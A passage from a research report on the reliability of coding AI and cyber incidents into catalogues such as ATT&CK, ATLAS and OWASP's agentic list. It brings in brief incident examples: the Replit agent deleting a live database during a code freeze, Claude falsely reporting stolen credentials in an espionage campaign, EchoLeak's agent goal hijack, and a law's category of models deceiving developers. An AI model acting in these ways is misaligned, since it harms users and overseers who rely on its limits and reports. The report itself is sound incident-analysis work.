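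Definitions also differ on how directly AI must be involved. Agarwal and Nene object to AIAAIC's inclusion of smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre, because no AI application produced it. They also doubt that a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft fits the OECD's definition. Their first objection is sensible if the aim is to study how AI systems fail. But the OECD's definition covers harm caused indirectly by the development of an AI system, and it mentions intellectual property rights. A careful coder could include both cases under that definition, although the lawsuit was still only an allegation.

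### One event or thousands

The GTG-1002 campaign had roughly 30 targets, a handful of victims and one entry in ATT&CK, so a coder could reasonably count it as 30 incidents, a handful or one. ATT&CK's users know this problem from other campaigns, but an intrusion has a victim organisation and usually a beginning and an end, which other AI incidents may lack.

Many AI incidents have neither a clear victim nor clear dates. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the system came into use, and hard to say when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. An editor can record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. They also discuss reports that YouTube recommended election fraud content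 disproportionately to sceptical users. This may have harmed society even if no individual can show an injury.

The same fault can also repeat many times. When millions of people use a chatbot, even a rare error can affect thousands of them. The AI Incident Database's editors proposed treating repeat events as variants of a known incident if they involve the same system, similar harm and the same causes. This is a sensible way to keep the database manageable, but editors can't apply it without knowing the causes, and news stories often don't give them. Two editors who disagree about why two cars crashed may also disagree about whether the crashes are one incident or two.

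The agent registry has explicit rules for merging and splitting records, so readers can at least see what each record represents. But a large malware campaign and an attack on one person each count as one record, so the share of records with a given label can't show what share of affected people experienced that kind of event.

### Could AI incidents be easier to code?

Some AI incidents may well be easier to code than ordinary intrusions. Coders have fewer labels to choose from, since ATLAS has about 170 and OWASP's agentic list has ten, compared with ATT&CK's 706. AI companies can also keep the exact prompts, answers and commands, a more complete record than many intruders leave.

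Coarser labels would help coders agree on EchoLeak. Under the registry's rules for the OWASP list, attacker-supplied content that redirects an agent is Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), and two coders would probably both choose it. Coarser labels would help less with the Replit case, where the disputed labels are already coarse. A short list also gives engineers less detail. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open problem whether any scheme can cover all incidents without overlaps and still be detailed enough to be informative.

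Of the six disputed points in the table for the espionage case, the first four are mostly questions of fact, such as whether the new account was local and how Claude connected to other systems. Complete logs of Claude's commands might settle most of these, but they wouldn't settle whether lying to a model is prompt injection or whether an attacker's notes count as generated content.

Coding AI incidents may therefore be easier than ATT&CK coding when an attack passes through one company's service, or when someone kept a full trace of an agent's failure. The high agreement among Microsoft's engineers on four root causes supports this. Anthropic's mapping of banned accounts is weaker support because it included only accounts with detailed evidence.

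Even a laboratory's logs cover only part of an incident. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only how the group used Claude. Automatic monitoring also misses many failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which 38.3% of incidents were reported by people rather than monitors. A shorter list would make coders agree more often about harm that builds up across society, disputes between several companies and events known only from the press, but it would not give them better evidence about the cause.

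### The causes compared

| Cause of disagreement | Does it carry over? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping definitions | Carries over | Sending one email fits both Retrieval Content Crafting and RAG Poisoning |
| Missing detail | Carries over | Anthropic doesn't say how the stolen data left, and the agent registry has no data on tool access |
| Inferred intent | Carries over in part | Prompts can reveal an attacker's purpose or disguise it, but the Replit case had no attacker |
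| Level of detail | Carries over in part | ATLAS has sub-techniques, while OWASP's lists have one level |
| Several valid labels | Carries over | 350 of 451 in-scope registry records have more than one OWASP code |
| Version change in the catalogue | Carries over | Generate Content didn't exist when Anthropic published its report, and ATLAS changes monthly |
| Version change in the AI system | New | A long-running incident can involve several versions of a model |
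| News stories instead of logs | New | Reports of car crashes often lack the details that would distinguish one failure from another |
| False records written by the AI | New | Claude reported stolen credentials that didn't work |
| Causes that nobody can establish | New | Logs may be gone, and they can't show what would have happened otherwise |
| Responsibility spread over several parties | New | No single organisation may see all the signs of an incident |
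| Different definitions of an incident | New | Only 184 of 487 registry records involve realised harm |
| Different counting units | New | The Dutch benefits scandal could be one incident or one for each family |

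## What would make coding consistent across reporters?

No remedy addresses every cause of disagreement, so consistent coding needs several together. Small research teams have tried all the obvious ones, but there is little evidence for any single remedy because the teams have rarely compared coders who had it with coders who didn't.

### Attaching evidence to each label

When two coders choose different labels, the labels alone don't show whether they read different sentences or read the same one differently. *CTI-Rationale*, a dataset of 100 public threat reports from eight security vendors, also records why annotators chose each label. Two annotators coded the reports independently, paragraph by paragraph, using version 18.1 of ATT&CK. For each label, they copied the shortest phrase that justified it, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, listed similar techniques they had rejected, and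 wrote a short explanation. They then discussed their disagreements and produced an agreed set of 1,741 labels.

The format would also suit AI incidents. The table applies it to the script in the invented intrusion report and to the Replit database deletion. The entries are illustrative, and the first and last fields are not part of the dataset's format.

| Field | Intrusion | AI failure |
|---|---|---|
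| Catalogue and version | ATT&CK, version 20 | OWASP agentic list, December 2025 |
| Label | Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) | Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02) |
| Evidence in the report | A script then ran | The agent deleted a live database during a code freeze |
| Confidence | 5 | 2 |
| Rejected alternatives | PowerShell (T1059.001), Visual Basic (T1059.005) | Rogue Agents (ASI10) |
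| Reason | The report doesn't name the language | The agent used a tool it had access to |
| Missing fact | The scripting language | What the agent had permission to do |

If a second coder chose Rogue Agents for the database, the two records would show that both coders had considered the same two labels and lacked the same fact. Anyone who later learned what permissions the agent had could choose between the labels without coding the incident again from scratch.

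The two annotators agreed well on passages they had both coded. Kappa was 0.86 for the technique, and the Jaccard index was 0.80 for the quoted phrases and 0.69 for the rejected alternatives. But the sets of techniques they assigned to each paragraph overlapped by only 0.42 on average. Before the discussion, one annotator had 1,393 labels and the other 1,322, so they had missed at least 20% and 24% of the agreed set, respectively. Coders who must quote evidence have to justify the labels they choose, but they can still overlook a behaviour entirely.

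Confidence ratings take seconds to record, and the annotators were fairly consistent about them (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78). An "unknown" value is also easy to record, and it prevents disagreements in which one coder guesses and another leaves the field blank. But coders can use it to avoid difficult decisions, so studies should report agreement on "unknown" separately from agreement on actual labels.

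### Relabelling the TRAM dataset

*CTI2TTP* has the most thorough coding procedure of the ATT&CK studies. The researchers began with TRAM, a widely used set of 150 threat reports in which sentences are labeled for 50 common techniques. They found labels wrongly applied to some sentences that described only background or ordinary system activity, and labels missing from others that described a technique in unusual words.

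Three analysts with ATT&CK experience first practised on ten other reports. Each then independently checked 21 of the TRAM reports, marking every label as correct, wrong or uncertain and proposing any that were missing. They settled contested cases by majority vote, and whoever cast the deciding vote had to cite MITRE's description of the technique. The corrected set has 665 labels in 2,066 sentences.

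The kappa for the contested cases was 0.74, which is surprisingly high for cases that needed a vote. When three people disagree on a yes-or-no question, only one of the three pairs can agree, so the contested set must have included many cases on which the analysts already agreed. Some of these were probably missing labels that all three had proposed, because every proposed addition went to the joint session. The 0.74 is therefore a poor measure of how well people agree on hard cases.

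The researchers also built a benchmark of 150 newer reports. Its three annotators had to pass a test on 30 sentences, read a 20-page guide and code five practice reports. Two of them then coded each report independently, and the third settled their disagreements. To catch drift, each annotator recoded 5% of their earlier sentences and coded 15 planted sentences with known answers. Kappa before adjudication was 0.76, but nobody tested the parts of this procedure separately, so it is unclear which helped.

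Double coding roughly doubles the reading time, and adjudication adds more. Double coding is the only remedy here that reliably finds omissions, because the second coder can notice what the first missed. It also lets the team measure agreement, provided they keep each coder's original labels.

### Rules for confusable cases

The *CTI2TTP* annotators disagreed mostly about three kinds of sentence, and a short rule could cover each:

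- When a sentence describes two actions, such as stealing a password and then moving to another machine, coders should label both.
- When a sentence implies a technique by describing its effect, the guide should say how strong the implication must be.
- When a sentence gives the goal but not the method, coders should record the tactic and mark the technique as unknown.

The last rule would have settled how to code the stolen data in the GTG-1002 example. The first rule would have removed much of the disagreement over EchoLeak.

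Rules also need definitions of their terms. About two thirds of the technique mentions in the dataset by Lange and colleagues are labelled "implicit", compared with only 65 of 1,741 in *CTI-Rationale*. The reports can't differ that much. Lange and colleagues seem to call a mention implicit if the text doesn't name the technique, whereas *CTI-Rationale* uses the word only when the reader has to infer the behaviour itself.

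Somebody has to write a guide once and then maintain it as the catalogue changes. No study here compares coders with and without such a guide.

### Training on shared examples

In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models*, calibration brought three experts to almost perfect agreement, but they were scoring material about web attacks, not choosing techniques. A fourth expert who rechecked their scores agreed with them less, at 0.85 on a measure where 1 is perfect. On a second dataset, agreement was only 0.72 to 0.74 among the calibrated experts and 0.59 in the recheck. Some of what the experts learned seems to have applied only to the people and examples in the calibration.

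Aviation researchers have tested training with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), a scheme for coding the human errors behind accidents. In *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, air traffic controllers and human factors specialists worked through the same training book and then coded 14 military air traffic control incident reports. Agreement was similarly low in both groups. However, a 2015 review, *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, found higher reliability with more training and when users kept closely to the original scheme. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (2016) also found the scheme reliable.

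Workbook training is the cheapest kind to offer hundreds of companies, so the poor result with controllers and specialists is discouraging. Practice with feedback probably works better, but it needs examples with agreed answers. *TechniqueRAG* counts only about 10,000 public examples for more than 550 techniques and sub-techniques, an average of about 18 each, unevenly spread. For failure causes, a shared set of worked examples would have to be built almost from scratch.

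### Coarser labels

Merging labels into broader categories helps only a little. The *CTI-Rationale* annotators' kappa was 0.89 for tactics and 0.86 for techniques. Merging also doesn't help when one person codes a passage and another leaves it uncoded.

Results from software seem to favour coarser labels more strongly, though this may partly reflect how they were scored. *Constructing Multi-Label Hierarchical Classification Models for MITRE ATT&CK Text Tagging* (Crossman, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy of about 94% on tactics and 82% on techniques. For the 94% figure, a tactic was counted as correct if it was among the program's top three guesses. An earlier version with one guess got about 82% of tactics right.

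*A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) finds that sub-techniques are more ambiguous than techniques because they need more specific context. In *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), however, language models that named the right technique usually named the right sub-technique too.

It seems best to merge labels one pair at a time, when coders keep confusing the two and the difference wouldn't change what anyone does about the incident. The database should still store the finer label where a coder chose one, because a program can later convert sub-techniques to techniques but can't recover a sub-technique from the technique alone.

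### Language models as coders

If every organisation used the same model with the same instructions, differences between human coders would largely disappear, but the labels could still be wrong.

The program in *CTI2TTP* works in four stages. A language model splits the report into single behaviours. Ordinary software then finds the passage of up to five sentences that best matches each behaviour. The model proposes five techniques for each behaviour. It then scores each proposal against the passage and MITRE's description of the technique, and keeps those that score at least 0.7. The researchers compared this program with a single prompt asking the same model to reason step by step.

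| Model | F1, single prompt | F1, four stages | Precision, four stages | Recall, four stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% | 95.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 58.0% | 61.3% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.8% | 71.1% | 65.1% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 94.4% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 57.9% | 66.6% | 57.8% | 80.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 62.6% | 71.0% | 67.1% | 77.9% |

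On the corrected TRAM reports, the four stages raised GPT-4o's F1 from 13.0% to 76.5%. With GPT-4o, the program cost about 23 cents and took 92 seconds per report, compared with about 1 cent and 6 seconds for the single prompt.

Without the stage that matches each behaviour to a passage, the program's recall on the newer reports fell by 18 percentage points and its precision by 9. This is the best evidence that tying labels to quoted text improves them, although people may not benefit as much as the program did.

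The table also shows that sharing a procedure isn't enough, because F1 ranges from 58% to 87% depending on the model. Results also vary with the cut-off. With GPT-4o, a low cut-off gives recall above 98% but precision of 63% to 72%, while a high one gives precision above 90% but lowers recall somewhat. Two companies running the same program with different cut-offs would submit lists of different lengths for the same attack.

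Other 2026 studies report very different levels of accuracy:

- Ryan and colleagues tested seven open models on single sentences, with 211 techniques to choose from. The best F1 was 22%.
- For *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned reports into plans for imitating the attack. About 74% of the techniques in its plans were in the reports, and the plans included 52% of the reports' techniques. About 5% of the steps had an identifier that didn't exist in the ATT&CK version used, an error that a reporting form could reject automatically.
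- The system in *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026) listed 23.6 techniques per report on the data from Lange and colleagues, against 7.6 for an older tool. Its precision on tactics was 51%.

These tasks differ too much to rank the models. Most of the models are also well behind the best now available, so the scores probably understate what current models could do.

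Scoring methods also cause differences. CTI-REALM, a test in which AI agents write detection rules, gives credit for a correct identifier anywhere in the agent's output and doesn't penalize wrong ones, but it gives no credit for a sub-technique when the answer key lists its parent. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) scored only the labels on the finished rule and had judges accept equivalent techniques. Scores for three GPT-5.6 models rose by 0.23 to 0.36, while Mistral-Large-4's rose by only 0.06.

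### Why a consistent model can be wrong

A model's mistakes come largely from its training and instructions, so running it again tends to repeat them. *CTI2TTP* ran the single prompt three times on 50 reports, and F1 stayed at about 55%, varying by only 0.1 points.

Different models can also make the same mistakes. *A SoK for SoCs* tested three models, which reached an F1 of 0.71, but all three missed Masquerading (T1036), in which an attacker makes something malicious look legitimate, in 21 reports that had the label. For ten techniques, every model missed labelled cases and also reported the technique in cases without that label. If three companies each used one of these models, they would appear to agree closely on Masquerading, but their counts would be far too low, and a majority vote among the models wouldn't correct them.

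High agreement with an answer key is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the key contains one team's decisions about implied behaviour and completeness. The *CTI2TTP* annotators and the last stage of the program both used MITRE's descriptions as their standard, which may explain part of the 87%. An organisation that labels every plausible technique would disagree with both.

The 51% precision on tactics may be too low, because some of the extra tactics may be real ones missing from the answer key. Testing a model against several organisations' labels for the same reports would show how much its score depends on the choice of key. GPT-5-mini's agreement with two annotators on AI incident responses was encouraging, but those annotators worked from the same instructions.

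### Who should assign the codes

Reporters could code their own incidents, or they could supply the facts and leave the coding to a central team.

Reporters know more about an incident than a central coding team does, because they can read their own logs and ask their engineers what happened. But every reporter would need training and the current catalogue, and many would have an interest in choosing a cause for which someone else is to blame. A central team can use one version of the catalogue and one set of rules, and can recode old incidents when the catalogue changes, though it sees only what reporters send.

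NASA codes reports centrally in its Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and others describe safety problems in their own words, and NASA's analysts process and code the reports before releasing them. *Project AVIAN-S* counts 6,428 public reports on events in 2019, and notes that outside researchers often reread reports and label the factors they care about by hand. NASA's codes evidently don't cover everything researchers want to study, but researchers can add their own because the narratives are public.

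The published agreement figures in aviation come mainly from studies of HFACS and don't show how consistently NASA's analysts code. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* reports that such studies are rare across high-hazard industries. Agreement was low among human factors specialists, so staffing a central team with experts doesn't guarantee consistent coding.

For AI incidents, central coding looks better, provided that reporters supply enough facts. It would be affordable at the AI Incident Database's current rate of about 600 new incidents a year. If two people each spent an hour on every incident, coding would take about 1,200 hours a year, less than one full-time job.

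Reporters could still suggest a code, as long as the central coders didn't see it until they had chosen their own. Comparing the two codes would give an ongoing measure of agreement between organisations with almost no extra work. MITRE could try this in its AI incident sharing initiative.

### What current rules require

None of the main reporting rules and standards requires a technique or failure code, so they already leave coding to whoever receives the report. But they mostly don't require the facts a coder would need.

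Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those that cause death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. The reporting deadline is 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Sidhu and colleagues explain that reporters use the European Commission's template to describe what went wrong and the likely cause, and give definitive causes in a final report. These descriptions provide useful facts only if they are detailed.

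Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists the reporting duty in Article 73 as in force since August 2, 2026. But a law amending the AI Act took effect a few days earlier and delayed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Few reports may arrive until those obligations apply. The amendment helps central coding because the EU's AI Office will receive some of the reports directly, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

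California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most capable AI models. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's internal parameters without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
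- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that increases catastrophic risk

These kinds are closer to a cause code than anything else in the three laws, but they are very broad and would exclude nearly everything in today's incident databases. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, now uses California's definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

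The OECD's common reporting framework is voluntary and has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a data format in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026). The field closest to a failure code records how the AI system relates to the incident. It has six standard values, including "direct cause" and "human error".

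One value, "overreliance and intentional misuse", would apply both to a nurse who trusted a chatbot too much and to the spies who used Claude, so coders could agree perfectly on it without separating accidents from attacks. The name and version of the AI system, any link to the model or its training data, and the steps to reproduce the incident are all optional.

ETSI's document also contradicts itself in ways that would produce inconsistent records. Its text allows free-form answers in the relationship field, but the machine-readable version allows only the six values. Its severity list includes "incident" twice, once apparently in place of the OECD's "disaster".

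Future standards could still add a technique field. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) acknowledges that AI safety and AI security need different information, and names a third part for security incidents. ETSI's *TC SAI* page lists the first two parts among its standards but not the third. International standards bodies are also drafting ISO/IEC 25870, which NIST's *ISO/IEC 25870* describes as a minimal set of data elements based on the OECD framework. Its drafters could still require reports to include the system's version, its permissions and the evidence for the stated cause.

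### Rules for changing the catalogue

ATT&CK's history suggests a few rules for any catalogue of AI techniques or failure causes:

- Never give an old identifier a new meaning. MITRE broke this rule with TA0005 in version 19.
- Store the catalogue's name and version with every label.
- Publish a crosswalk with every release, and mark the labels that a person has to check against the original report because the old category has split.
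- Keep old definitions online permanently.

These rules cost little if a catalogue adopts them at the start, but adding versions to old labels later is much harder.

Because MITRE updates ATLAS monthly, a reporting scheme also needs a rule for which release coders use. It could use one release for a whole year. Coders would wait longer for new labels, but they could mark an incident as having no suitable label and describe the behaviour in words. The central team could then recode those incidents once a year.

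### The missing experiment

A study could measure agreement across six organisations, such as AI developers, security companies, regulators and incident databases, by recruiting two coders from each. All 12 would independently code the same 200 incidents, half with an attacker and half without, using the same frozen versions of ATLAS and a list of failure causes.

Twelve coders make 66 pairs, 6 of colleagues and 60 of people from different organisations. If colleagues agree much more than people from different organisations do, then each organisation's own coding habits probably cause much of the disagreement. At half an hour per incident, the coding would take 1,200 hours in total.

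Coders should first find and label the behaviours or causes themselves. In a second round, they should all label the same marked passages, which would separate cases where a coder missed something from cases where coders chose different labels. Some incidents should come with logs and others with only news stories, to show how much disagreement better evidence would remove.

The study should report agreement for each label and how many times coders used it. The sample needs to be chosen carefully, because a label that applies to 2% of incidents will appear only about 10 times in a random sample of 500. If two coders agree on 7 of those 10 cases, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate of agreement runs from about 40% to 89%. Narrowing that to about 10 percentage points either way would take about 80 cases, or about 4,000 random incidents, which is more than twice as many as the AI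 Incident Database contains.

Researchers can get enough cases of the rarer labels by choosing incidents that are likely to involve them, plus some that only appear to. With 20 labels and an average of three per incident, 200 incidents would provide about 30 cases of each label. If coders agreed on 70% of 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval would be about 52% to 83%, which is narrow enough to identify labels with clearly poor agreement. Researchers shouldn't rely on one model's labels to choose the incidents. They should also publish the raw counts, because kappas would be higher in this sample than in ordinary use, where the labels are rarer.

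After the first round, the organisers should rewrite the rules for the labels that failed and give the revised rules to 12 new coders who have never spoken to the first group. A control group should code the same incidents with the old rules. This would test whether written rules alone can get coders to agree.
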